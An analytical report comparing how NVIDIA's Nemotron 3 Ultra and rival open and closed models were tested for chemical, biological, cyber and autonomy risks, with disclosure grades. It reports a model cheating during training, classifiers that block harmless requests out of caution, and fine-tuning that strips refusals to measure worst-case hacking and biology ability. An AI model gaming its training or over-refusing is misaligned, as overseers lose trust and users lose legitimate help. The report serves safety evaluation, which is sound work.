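NVIDIA's audits found that some outside models occasionally aligned with "specific political entities" or promoted nationalistic narratives, so it used keywords to filter such examples out of the training data. It doesn't describe a similar check for weak refusals or hazardous knowledge inherited from outside models.

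How much ability passed from the specialist teachers to Ultra varied by subject. NVIDIA measures this as the share of the gap between student and teacher that the scoring process closed:

share closed = (Ultra after − Ultra before) / (teacher − Ultra before)

On SWE-Bench Verified, Ultra's score rose from 65.8 to 71.7, closing 88% of the gap to a teacher that scored 72.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, its score rose from 25.6 to 26.7, closing 17% of the gap to a teacher that scored 32.1. On an earlier version of Terminal Bench, it overtook its teacher, scoring 54.0 against 50.0.

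NVIDIA explains that a teacher model can only score what the student model generates. If Ultra never produces the reasoning that a hard question needs, the teacher has nothing useful to reward. Tool use depends more on choosing well among steps the student already takes.

If the same pattern holds for harmful tasks, this form of distillation would improve cyber and autonomous abilities more than expert knowledge of biology or chemistry. This is a guess based on ordinary benchmarks, and Ultra also learned science more directly by imitating written solutions. The Terminal Bench result is firmer evidence that a student model can surpass its teacher, as NVIDIA had already found with Nemotron-4 340B.

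### Chemistry and malicious code

At least four datasets listed in Ultra's card are specifically about chemistry. One uses questions from a collection called ChemData 700K, one came from a vendor, and two draw on ChEMBL and ZINC, large databases of molecules used in drug discovery. NVIDIA built another dataset, "Synthetic Malicious Code and Agentic Security," from in-house data and discloses neither its size nor the model that generated it.

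The names alone are no reason for alarm. Drug databases are standard training data for chemistry, and training on ordinary chemistry questions can make a model more useful to students and pharmaceutical companies. The malicious-code data is listed next to the prompt-injection data, which suggests a defensive purpose, perhaps teaching Ultra to refuse requests for malware or to recognise dangerous code before running it.

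The card has no result to go with the data. None of the 26 benchmarks is devoted to chemistry, although GPQA includes some chemistry questions. NVIDIA could have started with MoleculeNet, the chemistry benchmark it suggests adapting in its own framework. For malicious code, a refusal rate would show whether the training changed the model's behaviour, and a set of hacking challenges would show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

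The subject of the training data is a poor guide to where a model improves. NVIDIA gave its science and reasoning teacher model a final round of reinforcement learning on subjects such as humanities and sociology. The model got significantly better in every area, including mathematics and science, which evidently surprised the developers. A reader who searches a list of datasets for "chemistry" or "malicious" could easily miss what made the biggest difference.

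### What outsiders can do with the recipe

NVIDIA has published more about Ultra's training than most developers would. It released the base model, the finished model, the compressed version and a reward model, along with major portions of the data, the training recipes, many of the training environments, and the software settings for repeating its evaluations. It also disclosed that training became unstable twice and that it never found the cause of the second episode, so it cut the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

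Outside testers can measure the base model's knowledge with less interference from refusals, because it hasn't gone through the 135,000 safety examples. They can also check whether the training data includes questions from a benchmark such as WMDP, which would inflate the score. The training environments make it easier to fine-tune the model for a fair test of its limits.

The recipe is incomplete. Some datasets are private, others require NVIDIA's approval, and the card lists the size of many datasets, including all four chemistry sets, as "Undisclosed". Running even the compressed model takes a server with eight H100s, and fine-tuning takes far more, which rules out many academic groups. Tests of hazardous biology also need specialists and secure handling, which open data doesn't supply.

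The larger limitation is that nobody can determine a model's abilities just from knowing what went into it. NVIDIA needed benchmarks to find out that its humanities training had improved performance in mathematics. Openness makes it easier for others to test Ultra, but it doesn't replace testing.

### Grades for the three models

| Risk | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
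| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyber | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Step 1 on the five-step scale is "no mention" and step 2 is "risk named." Nemotron 3 Ultra gets step 2 for cyber because its model card lists training data on malicious code, so NVIDIA evidently had the risk in mind. The grade is generous, since it rests on one line in a table. As with Llama-Nemotron Ultra, warnings about attacks on the model's users don't count towards the grade.

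The report gets a low autonomy grade even though it describes cheating in detail, because NVIDIA doesn't present cheating as a risk to anyone outside the training process and promotes long autonomous work only as a strength.

The grades for Nano and Super are less certain than those for Ultra because they are based on the models' subcards. Nano and Super also each have a long technical report, and a discussion of dangerous capabilities in either report would raise that model's grade.

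### Nemotron 3.5 and Nemotron 4

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 2 June 2026, two days before Ultra (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA advises Ultra's users to add this kind of guardrail.

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the 30-billion-parameter model from August, is a general model rather than a safety tool. NVIDIA promotes it for "always-on agents" and describes it as easy to train further and able to run anywhere. These features make autonomy testing more relevant, because an agent that runs all day on someone's own hardware has less supervision than a chatbot. NVIDIA doesn't mention autonomy testing in its sales points, which are speed, adaptability and ease of deployment.

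NVIDIA also plans to develop a Nemotron 4 family with partner laboratories. Despite the similar name, this is a newer generation than Nemotron-4 340B from 2024. If several developers work on one model, each could assume that another had tested it for dangerous capabilities. The technical report would need to state who ran the tests, on which version, and what they found.

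## How other open-weight models of similar strength have been tested

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra partly on outputs from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI tested that model for dangerous capabilities before release and published the results. American and British government institutes have since tested several Chinese open-weight models that compete with Ultra, mainly for cyber ability.

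According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active. It is much smaller than Ultra and weaker, scoring 80.1 on GPQA against Ultra's 87.0, and 62.4 on SWE-Bench Verified against 71.9. Yet OpenAI reported far more dangerous-capability testing for it than Nvidia reported for Ultra ten months later.

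### How OpenAI simulated a misuser

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in the three areas its risk policy covers: biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a threshold called "High", which in biology means the model could meaningfully help novices.

OpenAI first ran these tests on gpt-oss as released. In OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from refusal rates. They built private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused, and trained some of these further in biology or cybersecurity.

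OpenAI imagined a misuser who has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the private versions and described its methods only in general terms.

On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

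The table combines the biology results from the model card and the companion paper. "All models" means the gpt-oss versions and the models OpenAI compared them with.

| Test | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Retrained gpt-oss scored higher |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | All models scored higher |
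| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | All models fell between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 42% (median expert) | All models scored lower |
| Correcting errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | All models scored lower |

The models did well on questions about biological knowledge and worse at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the High threshold. That threshold was not far off, though, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released the previous month, as High in biology.

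All five tests concern biology, so they are only weak evidence about chemical weapons. OpenAI reports no capability test for radiological or nuclear weapons, although it filtered material about them out of the training data.

OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. If a filter aimed at biology made so little difference, NVIDIA's more general filter for harmful content probably didn't remove much hazardous knowledge either.

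### Cyber and AI research

OpenAI tested cyber capability with over 100 public hacking challenges and five simulated networks. It counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. On the professional-level challenges, the version with extra cyber training scored three percentage points below o3, OpenAI's strongest comparison model. No model completed any of the simulated networks unaided.

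Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges improved it very little. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. NVIDIA devoted much of Ultra's later training to long tasks and tool use. That training could prevent some of these weaknesses in Ultra, even if it included no hacking.

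Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

The self-improvement tests covered repairing software, reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers and replicating research papers. The gpt-oss models did not beat o3 or o4-mini on any of them. OpenAI didn't train a special version in this area because it considered the model well below the threshold. The self-improvement tests cover only part of autonomy, since they don't measure whether a model could acquire resources or avoid being shut down.

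### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its retraining method. They received a draft paper and unpublished details of the data and tests, and had a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

OpenAI made substantial changes to its testing, adding a troubleshooting test whose answers were not online, replacing an outdated virology test, and separating refusals from genuine failures. It also published the three urgent recommendations it rejected. One was to use a stronger agent set-up in every test, which OpenAI expected to add little.

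SecureBio also ran its own tests and found that the retrained gpt-oss generally outperformed an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison, but was less reliable and thorough than o3.

On the five-step disclosure scale, gpt-oss does much better than any Nemotron release.

| Risk | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 5 | Results against a threshold, with outside testers, though all for biology |
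| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | OpenAI filtered the training data but describes no test |
| Cyber | 4, close to 5 | Results against a threshold; outsiders reviewed the method but OpenAI ran the tests |
| Autonomy | 4 | Results against a threshold, for AI research and software only |

This work used OpenAI's best training methods and a lot of computing power, so a small developer could not easily copy it. NVIDIA could, because it already trains specialist versions of Ultra for software, web search and other subjects, and a version for hazard testing would need much the same equipment.

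### Government tests of Chinese models

In its technical report, NVIDIA compares Ultra with Z.ai's GLM-5.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5. It also compares one of Ultra's teacher models with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, about a month before Ultra came out.

CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, using nine benchmarks chosen before it saw any results. On the cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws on 285 difficult hacking challenges, the model solved an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across all subjects, CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, the gap had appeared to be about two months. This difference is a reason for some caution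 about any developer's comparison table, including NVIDIA's.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the successor to one of the models in NVIDIA's chart. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the same hacking challenges. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, it scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

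CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 was a content-safety test. It measured whether the model would answer sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models that month. Its main tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, were 70 short tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months.

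The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this shows that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems once someone has provided initial access.

NVIDIA can learn as much from the timing of the Kimi K3 test as from its result. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July. Offering a model as an online service first lets outsiders test it while the developer can still withhold the weights. Eleven days is enough time for a preliminary cyber test, but not for a human uplift study.

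The latest result is for a newer Kimi model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, covers three harder simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, and neither completed AISI's hardest network.

### Private tests and developers' own reports

Private evaluators have found broadly similar progress. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in one of the company's hardest suites, but that it solved none in another. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a combined cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026)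 found that GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

Biology has had less attention. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

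The government tests did not include the kind of retraining that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and AISI made no special effort to elicit each model's full capabilities. Although the models rarely refused the cyber tasks, a determined user could probably get better performance from them than the institutes did.

According to CAISI, Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. That resembles NVIDIA's disclosure for Ultra. CAISI's shorter reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking don't cover the developers' safety disclosures, so they don't show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot AI published such tests.

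None of these CAISI and AISI evaluations mentions a Nemotron model, probably because Ultra was an unlikely choice for either institute. CAISI's evaluations of open-weight models have mostly covered Chinese developers, with gpt-oss among the comparison models, and Ultra is American. AISI picked candidates for the most cyber-capable open model, and NVIDIA's own figures put Ultra behind Kimi-K2.6 at command-line work. Someone else may have tested a Nemotron model, since the weights are public.

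### Estimating Ultra's hacking ability from its general scores

Without a direct test, the obvious alternative is to assume that Ultra's hazardous abilities are similar to those of models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks. NVIDIA reports these scores for the full-precision version of Ultra and for competing models.

| Benchmark | Ultra | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 | Qwen-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
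| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.9 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 56.4 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 49.9 |
| GDPVal (professional assignments) | 46.7 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 34.6 |
| IOI 2025 (olympiad programming, share of points) | 95.0 | 76.1 | 97.5 | 73.6 |

Ultra belongs in this group, but its rank depends on the test. The four models score within about four points of each other on software repair, but their highest and lowest scores on command-line tasks are more than 17 points apart.

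CAISI's results allow a rough estimate for hacking. The table compares Ultra with six models that CAISI tested in 2026, with CAISI's scores rounded to whole numbers. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA's figures) | 72 | 87 | No result |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 87 | 32 |
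| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 90 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 91 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 91 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 96 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 91 | 48 |

GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro come closest to Ultra on the ordinary tests, and both scored 32% on the hacking challenges. A guess of about 30% for Ultra would be reasonable, but it could be far off, because models with similar scores on ordinary tests can differ widely at hacking. In the last two rows, Opus 4.8 scores six points higher than GPT-5.5 on software repair but 22 points lower on hacking.

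Even the hacking tests disagree with each other. On ExploitBench, those same two models were less than three points apart.

In an earlier CAISI comparison, from late 2025, the model with the higher general scores did better on only one of two hacking benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on SWE-Bench Verified (56.2 against 42.6) and GPQA (83.8 against 71.2). It also scored higher on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications (50.5 against 42.2), but gpt-oss solved more of the Cybench hacking challenges (49.5 against 40.0).

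These mismatches have two likely causes. Two models can reach the same software score through different training, and only one may have trained much on security work. A repair task also comes with a description of the problem, whereas an attacker often has to find the flaw and then connect several steps without breaking anything.

Differences in test conditions make comparisons of model strength more uncertain. CAISI measured gpt-oss at 42.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, while OpenAI reported 62.4 at the model's highest reasoning setting. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' and suggests that differences in prompts, tools and token budgets explain the gap. Ultra might also score lower than NVIDIA reported if CAISI ran the test, and it would then seem comparable to different models.

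The best evidence for the indirect method is that gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had similar general scores, also had similar biology scores, even though OpenAI had cut the biology data for only one of them. But OpenAI trained both models with related methods. NVIDIA's training differs from that of OpenAI and the Chinese developers, so the pattern may not hold for Ultra.

Biology scores are also hard to predict from one another. The same gpt-oss model outperformed average humans on virology questions but fell short of the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. Neither general science scores nor cyber results would show that difference. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from its cyber findings.

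### When equally capable weights are already public

NVIDIA could defend releasing Ultra untested by arguing that it adds no marginal risk. If another public model is at least as useful for every harmful task, and at least as easy to get and run, withholding Ultra would deprive honest users of a valuable model without stopping any attacker.

Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning for gpt-oss and supported it by comparing the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking on biology tests. On most of the tests, at least one of the three matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss running without web browsing. The exception was troubleshooting unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was significantly better than all three. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

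OpenAI had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so it probably underestimated their dangerous capabilities. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error for a company judging its own release.

For Ultra, the argument depends on several conditions:

- The public rivals must match Ultra on the hazardous task itself, and similar scores on ordinary benchmarks do not establish that.
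- The comparison must cover what a determined user could get out of each model, including through retraining.
- The rivals must be about as cheap and easy to use.
- They must already be available when NVIDIA releases the weights.

Ultra meets the condition on timing, since NVIDIA compared it with models that were already public. NVIDIA's case on cost is weaker. It advertises that Ultra generates text 4.8 times as fast as Kimi-K2.6 and 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 on the same type of hardware. This speed benefits customers, but it would also let an attacker make more attempts for the same money. The published training recipes and environments also make Ultra easier to adapt. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and retraining among the factors that test scores leave out.

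NVIDIA could have compared Ultra's hacking score with DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which CAISI had published a month before Ultra's release. If Ultra had done no better under the same conditions, which seems fairly likely given its general scores, NVIDIA would have had a respectable argument. The argument has much less support in biology, because the institutes' tests of these rivals don't measure biological capability.

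Another objection is that the baseline changes as new models come out. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss somewhat stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI found that they had closed the gap. The same weights would therefore have added more risk if OpenAI had released them several weeks earlier.

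A moving baseline also allows risk creep. Suppose each of ten new models scores three points higher on a hazardous test than the best open model before it. Every developer can call its contribution small, yet the tenth model scores 30 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and recommend judging absolute risk alongside marginal risk. A fixed capability threshold does that because it applies the same limit to the tenth model as to the first.

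On the institutes' 32-step network, the average for the best open model rose from step 11 with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 to step 17 with Kimi K3 in July. By November, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were also public.

Some people doubt that even a large advance in open models would do as much damage as the warnings imply. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights were released. Since "Black October", a wave of serious software vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely holds that view but is "nervous about it" and now expects an expensive period of adjustment.

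A surge of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because defenders who find and fix flaws produce them too. Lambert's case also concerns software, which people can patch quickly, so it provides little reassurance about biological weapons, where no comparable patch exists.

The marginal-risk argument is strongest for a model well behind the best open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A company in Amazon's position can point to a stronger open model, at least in general ability, but the company with the leading open model cannot. NVIDIA would lose this defence if its planned Nemotron 4 family took the lead among open models.

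Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to withhold the weights after a bad result, and it gives early warning to the people who have to defend against misuse. The testing doesn't itself make the model less dangerous. AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, and it can estimate that gap only for models that someone has tested.

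## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon report for their own models

A developer that keeps its weights private can give the full model to people it has vetted and a restricted version to everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026 after testing their models for dangerous capabilities, and they published their findings in system cards. Google and Amazon have published results from similar tests, and Amazon did so for a model that did not lead the field.

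### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use them. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version called Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic released its newest pair of models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

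Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that its safeguard classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution." It chose this wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, so in this case a test result directly changed what customers could do.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by customers of a programme for defensive work.

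NVIDIA can't divide access to Nemotron 3 Ultra in this way once it has released the weights, so it has more reason than Anthropic to find out beforehand what the model can do.

### Two thresholds for biology and chemistry

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty," that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

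For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran an exercise in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths. Graders then scored the reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
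| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Bacteriophage participants who said they couldn't have finished in time without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so the model made the work about seven times faster if the graders' estimate counts the same number of people. But the graders didn't think any of the reports described something likely to work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. Those weaknesses are the main reason to think it can't yet replace an expert.

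The exercise had no control group working without the model, so it measures uplift less strictly than a controlled study would. Graders estimated the time saved, and participants guessed how they would have done without the model. Teams also reported operational problems with the products and tools they used, so a better set-up might have produced better reports.

A model's refusals can also cause errors in the test results. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, with no safeguards. It gives some outside evaluators versions trained to refuse harmful requests and versions without that training. Wallace and colleagues took the same precaution when they tested gpt-oss.

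Nemotron 3 Ultra probably doesn't need a test this demanding, because CB-2 concerns replacing experts at the edge of their field and Ultra is well behind Mythos in general ability. CB-1 is the more relevant threshold for NVIDIA, since a model less capable than the leading ones can still help a beginner with something already known.

### Hacking scores and what OpenAI did about them

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) identifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical," the top level for cyber capability in its risk policy. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human guidance at each stage.

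Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists two of the scores. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test that CAISI also used, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, another exploitation test. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored much lower on both. In CAISI's July assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview got little more than half Astra's score on ExploitBench, though CAISI may have used a different set-up.

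At launch, OpenAI limited Astra to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, and blocked it from creating exploits. It planned to give trusted users more complex functions later. Reaching the top threshold therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. This is consistent with a policy that allows deployment when safeguards are good enough, but the same reasoning would not support releasing Astra's weights, because someone with the weights could remove the block.

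Anthropic's cyber tests for Mythos 5.1 included ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz (open-source software) and Firefox 147 (a version of the browser). Anthropic reports that the model matched or outperformed Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them.

Three weeks later, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack, but still temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks. Restricting one model delays access to its abilities for a limited time if the next one has them too, so a developer needs to test each release.

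### How METR tested for AI research ability

The most detailed outside testing of Anthropic's models concerns automated AI research. METR reviewed three Mythos models in 2026 and changed its methods as the models improved.

In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing harder tasks.

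By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee who tracks AI research ability. METR also had ten working days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to conduct open-ended research and write a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, was a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly.

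The speedrun also provided much of the evidence on Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) found this model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR considered full automation of AI research unlikely but was uncertain. It worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

Anthropic's assessment depends partly on how much AI speeds up the company's research. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. This capability threshold is unusually precise because it includes a number.

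A few days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the autonomy threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly objects to that decision.

METR's central estimate is 1.9, and its upper estimate is well above two. Anthropic's position is therefore defensible if the central figure is right and the doubling has to be sustained. But it leaves very little margin for error, and a more cautious company could act as if it had already reached the threshold.

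A simpler evaluation would be enough for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. METR's June method, which uses a set of hard tasks and a few open-ended ones, would be a better match. A weaker model would also be less likely to be too capable for the tasks to measure, so the result might establish an upper limit on its abilities, which METR couldn't do for Mythos 5.

### Amazon's test of a model behind the leaders

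Of these companies, Amazon is the most similar to NVIDIA. It is a large technology company that earns much of its money from selling computing, and its Nova Premier model, released in April 2025, was not the most capable available. Amazon promoted Nova Premier partly as a teacher for distilling smaller models, much as NVIDIA had promoted Nemotron-4 340B for generating training data.

That July, Amazon nevertheless published an evaluation of Nova Premier under its own safety framework. It covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Amazon combined automated benchmarks with expert red teaming and uplift studies, compared the results with the thresholds in its framework, and concluded that the model was safe to release.

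This weakens the argument that only the leading laboratories have reason to publish such tests. A developer whose model is less capable than the leading ones can expect a reassuring result and risks little by publishing it. Amazon also had an easier case than NVIDIA, because it kept Nova Premier on its own servers and could have restricted or withdrawn the model if the evaluation had missed something.

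Google's policy sets "critical capability levels" and, below them, alert thresholds that show a model is getting close. In its November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It also judged the model to be below the critical levels for CBRN weapons and AI research.

An alert threshold is useful for a company whose models trail the leaders because it gives the company time to prepare better tests and safeguards. NVIDIA could set one at a level that Ultra has not reached and report how close each new model comes to it.

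### Grades beside Nemotron 3 Ultra

The table uses the five-step disclosure scale, which runs from no mention of a risk (1) to results against a threshold with outside testers (5). It omits radiological and nuclear weapons because Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds don't cover them. A dash means the model has no grade for that risk, though the developer may still have published something about it.

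| Developer and model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber | Autonomy or AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | 4: detailed expert exercise, but no stated score that would trigger CB-2 | 4: compares models on several exploitation tests | 5: numerical threshold for acceleration, with METR testing from outside |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | – | 4: exploitation results and a Critical rating | – |
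| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 4: results below the critical level | 4: reached the alert threshold but not the critical level | 4: results below the critical level |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | At least 4: benchmarks, red teaming and uplift work against a threshold | At least 4: results against a threshold | At least 4: results against a threshold |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1: no mention | 2: one line about training data on malicious code | 1: no mention |

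The Google and Amazon grades describe those companies' practice in 2025. The grades measure how much a developer disclosed, so the 4s for Nova Premier and Mythos don't mean that the two models are equally safe or were tested equally well.

Anthropic misses a 5 for chemical and biological weapons because of a criticism that applies to most system cards.

### From a score to a decision

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell which results would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by "vibes." Mowshowitz thinks this usually produces good decisions, but worries that a series of modest improvements could carry a model past the threshold without any single result looking alarming enough to stop a release.

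Anthropic admits uncertainty about CB-2 and explains which weaknesses it considered disqualifying. It doesn't claim that its tests settle the matter automatically. The table of contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising thresholds can be sensible when experience shows that the old wording was poor, but it also makes the company's promises harder to check, particularly when models are approaching them.

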